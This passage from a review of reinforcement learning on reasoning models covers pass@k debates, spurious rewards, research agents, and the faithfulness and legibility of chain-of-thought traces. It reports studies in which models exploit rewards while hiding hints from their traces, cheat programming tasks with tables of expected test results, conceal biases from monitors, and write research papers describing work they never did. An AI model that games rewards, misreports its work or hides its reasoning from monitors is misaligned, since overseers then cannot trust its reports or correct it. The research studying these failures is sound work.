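These results are good evidence that developers can avoid most of the loss. The evidence that training expands a model's abilities is weaker, because the 10-point gain on the AIME amounts to three problems and scores on the other benchmarks barely changed. Some of the newly solved problems may also have been solvable before training, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

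Two other papers help explain why the studies disagree. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the damage in problems like B, which the base model rarely solves, and reduces it by keeping the model close to its original distribution on those prompts. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but it mostly sharpened a model that had first imitated solutions to the same questions. The paper suggests that imitation had left fewer solutions to discover.

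Two small experiments still gave opposite results in November 2026. *What Broke & Why* reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-weight OLMo model on GSM8K and found that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still call this sharpening, partly because simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity became no better at detecting planted reasoning errors. But by the pass@k definition, the 2.4-point rise in pass@256 looks like a small expansion.

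*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings. It reports that RLVR leaves the features a model learned in pretraining largely unchanged, so performance improves most on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what the model solves, but it also makes the model forget easy ones. On unfamiliar tasks, the model forgets less, and pass@k can rise.

The two claims also become harder to separate when a problem needs many steps. Suppose a proof requires 40 independent choices and the base model makes each correctly half the time. It will find the whole proof about once in a trillion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each choice to 95%, the chance of finding the whole proof becomes 13%. The base model could already make each choice, so each step is a case of sharpening, but in practice it would never have found the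 whole proof. Real reasoning steps are not independent, and the experiments above do not measure this effect. Still, it is one reason to doubt that what is already in the base model tightly limits what training can achieve.

### Habits present before training

Reinforcement learning amplifies some general habits, and models differ in how often they show these habits before training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. For example, a player might make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

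The researchers looked for four habits in the traces: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Llama rarely showed these habits, while Qwen showed all four more often, especially checking and backtracking. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example traces with these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Traces filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help.

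Llama also caught up after continued pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen for showing these habits. The cause therefore seems to be the text a model was trained on. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found "aha" moments in DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning.

When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. The results come from one game and two small models, so they do not establish that every model needs these habits beforehand. They do show that a modest amount of fine-tuning can shift the limit set by a base model.

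### Random and wrong rewards

If training mainly brings out behaviors the model already has, it might work even when the reward carries little information about the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
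| The most common answer among the untrained model's samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers clearly worked better on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

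Rewards assigned by coin flip favour no particular answer, so their upward and downward pushes should cancel out over many rollouts. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from these rewards to clipping in GRPO, which restricts rare tokens more than common ones. The pushes then no longer cancel exactly, and behaviours that were already common become more common.

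For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is writing Python code in the trace, although no software runs it. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. With both success rates unchanged, a rise to 90% would have lifted the score to only 57.6%. That accounts for about 8 of the 21 points, so more frequent code explains at most part of the gain.

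Contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's pretraining data contained benchmark problems, so even an uninformative reward could help the model retrieve memorised answers. The weak results on the newer AIME are consistent with this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model to memorised answers. However, it assumes part of what it sets out to explain, because it treats a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

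*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead stresses that clipped updates with random rewards change how varied the model's output is. Its training data is not among Qwen's listed sources, which is evidence that Qwen had not already seen that data, but not that it hadn't seen the test questions. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the grader accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, so some early gains from RLVR probably come from presenting answers in the format the grader expects.

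These explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes. The experiments do weaken any claim about reasoning based only on a higher Qwen score. The same problem affects the dispute over pass@k, because most of the experiments in that dispute also use Qwen models.

### Frontier results in mathematics and coding

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion weights and received far less training than the leading commercial systems, which can do things that no small open model can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on a recent bound of 240. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without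 its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for its predecessor.

The last comparison resembles a pass@k curve that rises at both ends, but it compares two finished products. OpenAI attributes Astra to combined advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and publishes no scores for the base model. Much of the gain could come from a better base model or from the way reinforcement learning builds on it.

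A new theorem also leaves open whether reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability. It shows that the finished system can go beyond what mathematicians had written down, which is a stronger result than any benchmark score. But the base model might have produced the key idea once in a million attempts, and nobody outside the company can check. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to sample the same model before and after that training, with the same amount of compute, on recent problems whose answers are hard to guess. If a proof takes a very long trace, drawing enough samples from the base model could be impractical.

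### Work without an answer key

Transfer can fail even between subjects with checkable answers. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on Minerva to its physics questions and free-form answers, since the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. Research is a harder test because people may disagree about what counts as a good result.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original papers' authors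 graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, gives the marks as 2 and 1 out of 6. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 and could run hundreds of experiments in a few days. But it settled on hypotheses too early, failed to turn back when a method did not work, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Reinforcement learning strengthens backtracking in number puzzles, but that habit apparently does not carry over automatically to abandoning a research plan.

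A larger test had a similar outcome. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine leading agents each write 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, though that is a strict standard. More seriously, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Rewarding agents for convincing papers could make this worse if the grader did not check those records.

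Having few attempts to learn from is probably an obstacle too, alongside the lack of an answer key. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents could measure their success by training a model and testing it, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the published technique's improvement. Each trial takes time and GPU hours, so an agent gets far fewer chances to learn from failure than a model practising competition problems.

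All three experiments test a model together with the software around it, and some experts quoted by Huxiu think tighter control by that software would fix part of the problem. None of the experiments compares the model with the same model before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether that training helped less with research than with mathematics or whether the model's research ability merely started from a lower level. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models to study whether the gap is growing.

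## Faithfulness, or whether the trace shows what produced the answer

Scores and proofs show how good a model's answers are, but not how the model reached them. A reasoning trace looks like a record of that process, and many researchers use it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that build on chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 medical papers in the sample, 16 did.

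*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers can't directly compare a trace with the model's reasoning, because that reasoning consists of billions of arithmetic operations with no agreed description in words. They instead test for properties that a faithful trace should have, and they have used "faithful" in at least three different senses.

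### Three meanings of "faithful"

A trace is causally faithful if changing it can change the answer. It is faithful as disclosure if it names the factors that influenced the answer. It is predictively faithful if a reader can use it to predict what the model will do with a slightly different input.

Suppose a model decides which job applicants to interview. For one of them it writes "experience 7, education 6, test 5, total 18, above the limit of 16, so yes". If someone changes the 7 to a 4 and lets the model continue, the total is 15 and the answer is no, so the answer depends on the trace. But suppose the model gave 7 points for experience instead of 4 because the applicant has a man's name, and the trace never mentions the name. The trace then fails on disclosure. A reader could correctly predict that a better test result would still lead to a yes, but would wrongly predict a yes for the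 same application under a woman's name. The result of a predictive test therefore depends on which inputs the researcher changes.

A trace can also reveal what decided the answer without affecting the answer itself. For example, a user might add "I think it's B" to a question, and the model might settle on B before writing anything, then write that it will go along with the user. This trace helps a reader predict what would happen if the user suggested C, but the model would still answer B if the trace were deleted.

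None of these meanings requires correct reasoning, which is why the experiments with swapped maze traces could not settle whether traces are faithful.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) expresses a related set of requirements in formulas, where P is the prompt, C is the trace and A is the answer.

- A trace is sufficient if H(A | C) is low. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the trace.
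- It is complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, which means that the prompt tells this reader nothing more about the answer.
- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

The interview trace meets all three requirements, even though it doesn't show that the name was decisive. The name affected the answer only through the 7, which is in the trace. A trace can therefore carry information to the answer without showing where that information came from.

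### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic set the pattern for causal tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one test, they cut a trace short and made the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the rest of the text. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer still doesn't change, the model may be ignoring what it wrote. They also replaced part of the trace with a paraphrase. Since a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording held hidden information.

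Paraphrasing did no noticeable harm. How much the answer depended on the trace varied widely between tasks, and on most of them larger models depended on it less. These models predated reinforcement learning on long traces. The tests also can't distinguish a model that corrects an inserted mistake from one that ignores the trace, because both give the same answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines at which step a model settles on its answer. It calls reasoning performative if the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. The study tried to predict the final answers of R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS from unfinished traces in three ways. The first used a probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's internal vectors. The second cut the trace short and forced the model to answer, as in Lanham's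 test. The third used a monitor, a separate language model that read only the text.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a common multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the trace, well before the monitor could predict the answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where zero means that the answer becomes predictable from the text as fast as from the internal state. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its internal state even on hard questions.

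When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it was over 90% confident from the start, according to the probe. It still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Much of this text is unnecessary. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy.

But the model's answer can still change after the probe reaches high confidence. On a question about Python, the probe gave 90% confidence to an answer that would have been right for an old version of the language. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched answers. Reasoning text after that point of high confidence can therefore serve as a check, even though it usually doesn't change the answer.

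Backtracking and sudden realisations were about half as frequent, per step, in traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 against 0.045). This weakens the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that nothing about the model's state can be inferred from an "aha". But the link holds only when comparing whole responses. Within a response, changes in the probe and changes of mind in the text did not reliably occur close together.

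In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at every step for nine open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to vectors from earlier layers to see which token those vectors make most probable. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps.

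This average is weak evidence by itself, because a trace that works towards a conclusion will naturally state it late. Also, agreement on MMLU-Pro was 90% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, 19% with 14 billion and 90% with 32 billion. This pattern looks more like an effect of answer format than of reasoning.

The causal tests in the same work are more convincing. The detectors flagged roughly 168,000 mismatches, of which 58% were steps at which the probability of the answer hardly moved. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at one of these flagged steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

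The two groups seem to disagree about how difficulty affects faithfulness. Boppana and colleagues found that the trace matched the model's internal state most closely on hard questions, whereas Li and colleagues found the weakest match where the trace improved accuracy most. One planning benchmark accounts for much of the correlation Li and colleagues found, so Boppana and colleagues' finding is probably more reliable.

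### Planted hints

To test whether a trace discloses what influenced the answer, researchers need a factor they know had an influence, and the easiest way to get one is to plant it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 points on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

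Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They asked the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA with and without a hint, and used six kinds of hint.

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A person, such as a Stanford professor, suggests an answer |
| Consistency | The conversation shows the model already giving an answer |
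| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in the worked examples and the hinted option in the question |
| Metadata | A block of data about the question includes an answer |
| Grader | Code that seems to check the answer reveals which one it accepts |
| Unethical information | A message gives the answer and tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access |

The score uses only cases in which the model gave some other answer without the hint and switched to the hinted one with it. A trace counts as faithful if it mentions the hint and relies on it. Some switches happen by chance, so the researchers corrected for them. Let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, q the share on which it switches to another answer that nobody hinted at, and n the number of options. The estimated share of hinted switches that the hint caused is

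α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the final score is the share of faithful traces divided by α, with a maximum of 1. Suppose that on 1,000 questions with four options, a model switches 200 times to the hinted answer and 80 times to one of the two other options. Chance then explains about 40 switches per option, so α is 1 − 40/200, or 0.8. If 50 of the 200 traces disclose the hint, the raw score is 25% and the corrected score about 31%.

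Claude 3.7 Sonnet's faithfulness score averaged 25% across the hints, and DeepSeek R1's averaged 39%. Both models scored lower on GPQA, the harder question set. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also measured how outcome rewards affect disclosure. As they trained a model on mathematics and programming, its faithfulness score rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. They then built six artificial environments in which a hint always pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned the reward. The model learned to exploit this on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its traces, even though the training did not penalise mentioning hints.

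*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models still mention cues significantly more often than ordinary models, even after accounting for false positives.

The exact percentages depend on how they are measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an average of 66.6% for R1 over five of the six hints, far above Chen and colleagues' 39%. Part of the gap may come from the judge, the language model that classifies whether a trace discloses the hint, because an older judge detects far fewer disclosures in the same R1 traces than a recent one does. The percentages also vary with the kind of hint. Across the models in *Lie to Me*, the average was 34.2% for consistency hints and 73.8% for leaked grader code.

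The correction for chance is also incomplete because it assumes that random switches spread evenly over the options. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the GPQA questions twice without a hint, it got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint is correct, such switches look as if the model used the hint without mentioning it.

Researchers also disagree about which influences a trace should disclose. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* criticises earlier work for treating a trace as faithful whenever a misleading cue failed to change a correct answer. Such cases made up 67–76% of its data, and many models did not mention the cue in them. But a cue that did not change the answer may have played no part in the reasoning, so omitting it is weaker evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

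Hints may also become less useful for testing faithfulness as models improve. Newer Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Anthropic therefore overstated the problem when it wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness because its models rarely fell for hints any more. For many recent models, outsiders see only a summary of the trace, so they can test only whether the summary mentions the hint.

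*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful traces also occur on ordinary prompts without planted hints, at relatively low rates.

### Tasks that require a trace

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" within a single forward pass, without needing to write about it. Its failure to mention such a hint is therefore weak evidence about what it would write if using the hint took several steps. Emmons and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish traces that rationalise an answer the model has already computed from traces that carry out the computation, and argue that only the second kind forces the model to reveal its reasoning.

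In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument. It replaced multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. It kept only problems that the model failed all ten times it tried them. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. A clue counted as requiring a trace if the model, asked to solve it without one, gave the right number at most 1% of the time. Three of Anthropic's original hints were trivial by this measure, since the model solved them without a trace at least 99% of the time.

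METR scored the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a large Qwen3 model by two standards. Strict faithfulness required the model to acknowledge that it had used a clue. Relaxed faithfulness also accepted a trace that showed every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", which equals 23. If the model writes that it saw 8 × 2 in a dream, then gets 16 and adds 7, its trace meets only the relaxed standard. A trace that attributes 23 to divine inspiration, without showing these steps, is unfaithful by both standards.

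In 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. The models therefore showed their working when the clues were complex, but did not always give an honest account of where it came from. OpenAI's o3, which saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

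The set-up was artificial in ways that probably improved the results. Without instructions to use the clues, models ignored many of them more than 85% of the time, so METR forcefully told them to use the clues. The runs without clues also came from easier problems and different prompts, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart. METR expects that simple behaviour, such as letting a protected characteristic influence a résumé review, will still not appear in the trace.

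In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on tasks that do require a trace. One task was to choose among many diagnoses for a patient with possible thyroid disease. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% probability of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so the trace could not be rationalising an answer the model already had. Then they removed one attribute, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

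If p₁ is the success rate with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers owe something to the attribute. With rates of 50% and 40%, R is 20%. If only 2% of the correct traces name the attribute as an influence, the model discloses it at most a tenth as often as it should. In the experiment, R was at least 19% for sex and 24% for a clinical attribute, and the models almost never named either as an influence.

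This is because a task can require a trace even when the factor in question can influence the answer without one. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish several degrees of necessity, and the table illustrates them with the influence of a patient's age.

| What requires the trace | Example | Disclosure in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model could give the diagnosis at once | Often poor, as with simple hints |
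| Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in one forward pass | Poor for some attributes |
| Processing the factor | Age slightly biases many of the written steps | Failures here too |
| Sustained work on the factor | The model has to reason about age over many consecutive tokens | Close to perfect in Emmons and colleagues' experiments, which very likely belong here |

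In the interview example, the applicant's name had the same kind of effect as age does in the row on processing the factor. It biased a number the model needed, but the model never discussed the name in its reasoning.

The argument from necessity still holds after these results, but in a narrower form. A current model probably has to write out a long plan to deceive someone, but a bias can tip its judgement without appearing in the trace. The medical example is open to some doubt, because sex is a legitimate consideration in diagnosis and a doctor might not mention it either. The method also shows only how often an attribute must have mattered across many answers, not which answers it affected. Still, a reader who used the trace to find out why the model chose a diagnosis would miss a factor that changed a fifth of the correct answers.

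### Predicting what the model will do

Predictive tests do not depend on tricking the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Another model, the predictor, then saw a similar case that differed in one or two features, and guessed how the first model would judge it. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

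NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor improves from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Most of the experiments used explanations written for users, but the experiments on reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

An explanation might help with prediction because it is sensible, not because the model has insight into itself. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The explanations do seem to contain some self-knowledge, but a different model with access to only the case and the answer could provide roughly nine tenths of their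 predictive value.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The average gain was much lower on such moral dilemmas (6.0%) than on diagnosing diabetes (42.8%).

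*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that faithfulness tests tend not to account for randomness, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by repeatedly sampling two models. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual gain of 35.6%. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall from 100%, but less than half.

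The positive evidence consists of averages over yes-or-no questions on which the models had no evident reason to mislead anyone. It shows that people should not discard explanations. This is compatible with everything the hint tests found, because a reader can learn a good deal about a model's criteria from its explanations without being able to rely on any particular one.

### Training for faithful traces

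Outcome rewards do not depend on whether the trace discloses what influenced the answer, but developers could add training that rewards this disclosure. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the predictive test into a training method. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and run the model with and without it. Another language model, the simulator, reads the trace from the run with the cue and predicts the model's answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites the trace to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful traces more probable and the misleading ones less probable.

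On four datasets, this improved a monitor's ability to detect the influence of cues in GPT-OSS by 31 to 48 points, measured as the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags and the share of other answers that it does not flag. On one dataset, a test of logical entailment, the monitor caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. If the model had simply mentioned every cue, there would have been many false alarms. Telling a model in the prompt to be faithful worked much less well.

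The trained model is more open about its biases but no less biased. One user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. The model argued that it was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered that it wasn't.

The gains did not extend far beyond the kind of cue used in training. For cues that argue against an option instead of for one, the score rose only from 53 to 57. Hase and Potts also tried more varied alterations, such as asking the same question about different things. The simulator's accuracy on these improved by about 2 points, but on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better traces. Training on either cues or these general alterations did not help with the other. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

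Counterfactual simulation training, like methods that reward mutual information between trace and answer, scores the content of the trace. Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and instead change which parts of the network's computation the update can reinforce, to keep the model from learning shortcuts directly from prompt to answer. One version blocks the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update, so the answer has to draw on the trace. Another, called CoT Gradient, leaves the computation as usual but lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight changes.

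The researchers tested CoT Gradient on a programming task in which a model could earn the full reward by repairing faulty code or by writing a table of the expected test results. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced many such tables, and the traces almost never revealed them. The model also cheated with CoT Gradient, but its traces usually showed it. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only in the test. Models trained either way followed the hints about equally often. They disclosed this less often as ordinary training progressed, but disclosure did not decline with CoT Gradient, which did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints.

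The effect carried over to hints the model had never seen in training, which is encouraging and more than Hase and Potts found between their two settings. However, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the experiments with hints, one measure of disclosure was whether the hinted number appeared in the trace, but a model that follows a hint may write that number only because it is about to give it as the answer. In the programming task, the researchers looked for the table in the trace. The table shows what the model was doing, but a trace can contain it without any admission of cheating. The models had between 1 and 12 billion weights, and the versions that block or mask attention already needed too many computing resources for the experiment with the 7-billion-weight model.

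## Legibility, or whether people can read the trace

A reader can check whether a trace mentions a hint only if they can understand the trace. Legibility is how well a person or another model can understand it. It doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound or faithful, so a confused trace with three wrong leads is still legible if a reader can follow it.

Clear wording is weak evidence that a trace is faithful. The interview trace in the previous section is perfectly clear, yet it doesn't reveal the influence of the applicant's name. A model may also depend on text that people can't read. The model whose vocabulary a developer scrambled with a secret list prints what looks like nonsense, but it needs that text to carry its intermediate results.

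### Measuring legibility

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade the legibility of traces from 0 to 4. A trace gets 4 if all of it is easy to follow and in the language of the prompt, 2 if parts make no sense or it mixes languages, and 0 if it is gibberish or entirely in another language. The assumed reader is the person who wrote the prompt, so a flawless Chinese trace for an English question gets 0. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the trace contains every step this reader would need to reach the answer, and the Chinese trace could still get full marks for it.

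To test the grader, the researchers corrupted good traces, for instance by encoding them or switching to a random language every few words. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. The researchers then graded traces from five models on hard problems the models had solved.

| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
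| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No trace scored below 2. The grader mostly took off points for circular or convoluted text, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. These scores are reassuring, but the researchers left out failed attempts, where a model is probably more likely to ramble, and could test only models whose raw traces they could obtain. The grader, being a language model, may also follow text that a person would give up on.

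*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a weaker model as the reader, giving it the first part of a trace and measuring how well it continues from there. It also penalizes length, repetition and backtracking, which Emmons and colleagues deliberately do not do. A 20,000-token trace in flawless English could therefore score well on their measure and badly on this one.

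### Why the wording can drift

If an odd synonym works as well as the usual word, an outcome reward raises and lowers its probability by equal amounts on average, but not exactly in any one batch. Each update leaves a small random change that the reward doesn't correct, and over thousands of steps these changes can add up.

Pressure to keep traces short pushes the drift toward abbreviation. Suppose a model often has to write "the case in which both numbers are equal", but in some rollouts it writes "eq case" instead and still gets the answer. A reward for brevity makes "eq case" more likely, whether or not an outside reader could tell what it means.

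*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange text, which can operate together. Deleting the strange words could help distinguish several of them. Performance should drop a lot if the model has developed a more efficient language, but little or not at all if the words are "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology for by-products without a function. GRPO could easily produce spandrels because it reinforces every token of a successful rollout, including a word that the model happened to repeat after a good step. Strange text might also help without meaning anything, by pushing an unproductive line of reasoning further back in the context so that the model can try something new. The other three possible causes are natural drift, deliberate concealment and a conflict between tendencies that training has left in the model.

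### Language mixing

R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in one trace. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = (words of the trace in the target language) / (all words of the trace)

*DeepSeek-R1* reports adding this number directly to the rest of the reward. A trace of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language gets 0.95, so it loses only 0.05, while a correct answer earns a whole point. Even this small penalty can affect training, because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. If all 16 rollouts for a problem are correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only because of language, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. A problem that would otherwise have taught the model nothing then trains it to keep to one language.

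DeepSeek tested how the language-consistency reward affects performance in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent throughout training, whereas without it they increasingly mixed languages. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and programming scores were slightly lower. A slight loss on one of two benchmarks in a small model is weak evidence that readable reasoning reduces accuracy, though people often cite R1 as proof that it does.

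Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tried to find which stage of training causes models to mix languages. They gave related models the same 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and counted the responses that switched between Chinese and English.

| Model | Training | Responses that switch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8 |
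| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 77.4 |
| QwQ-32B (later release) | The same | 29.2 |

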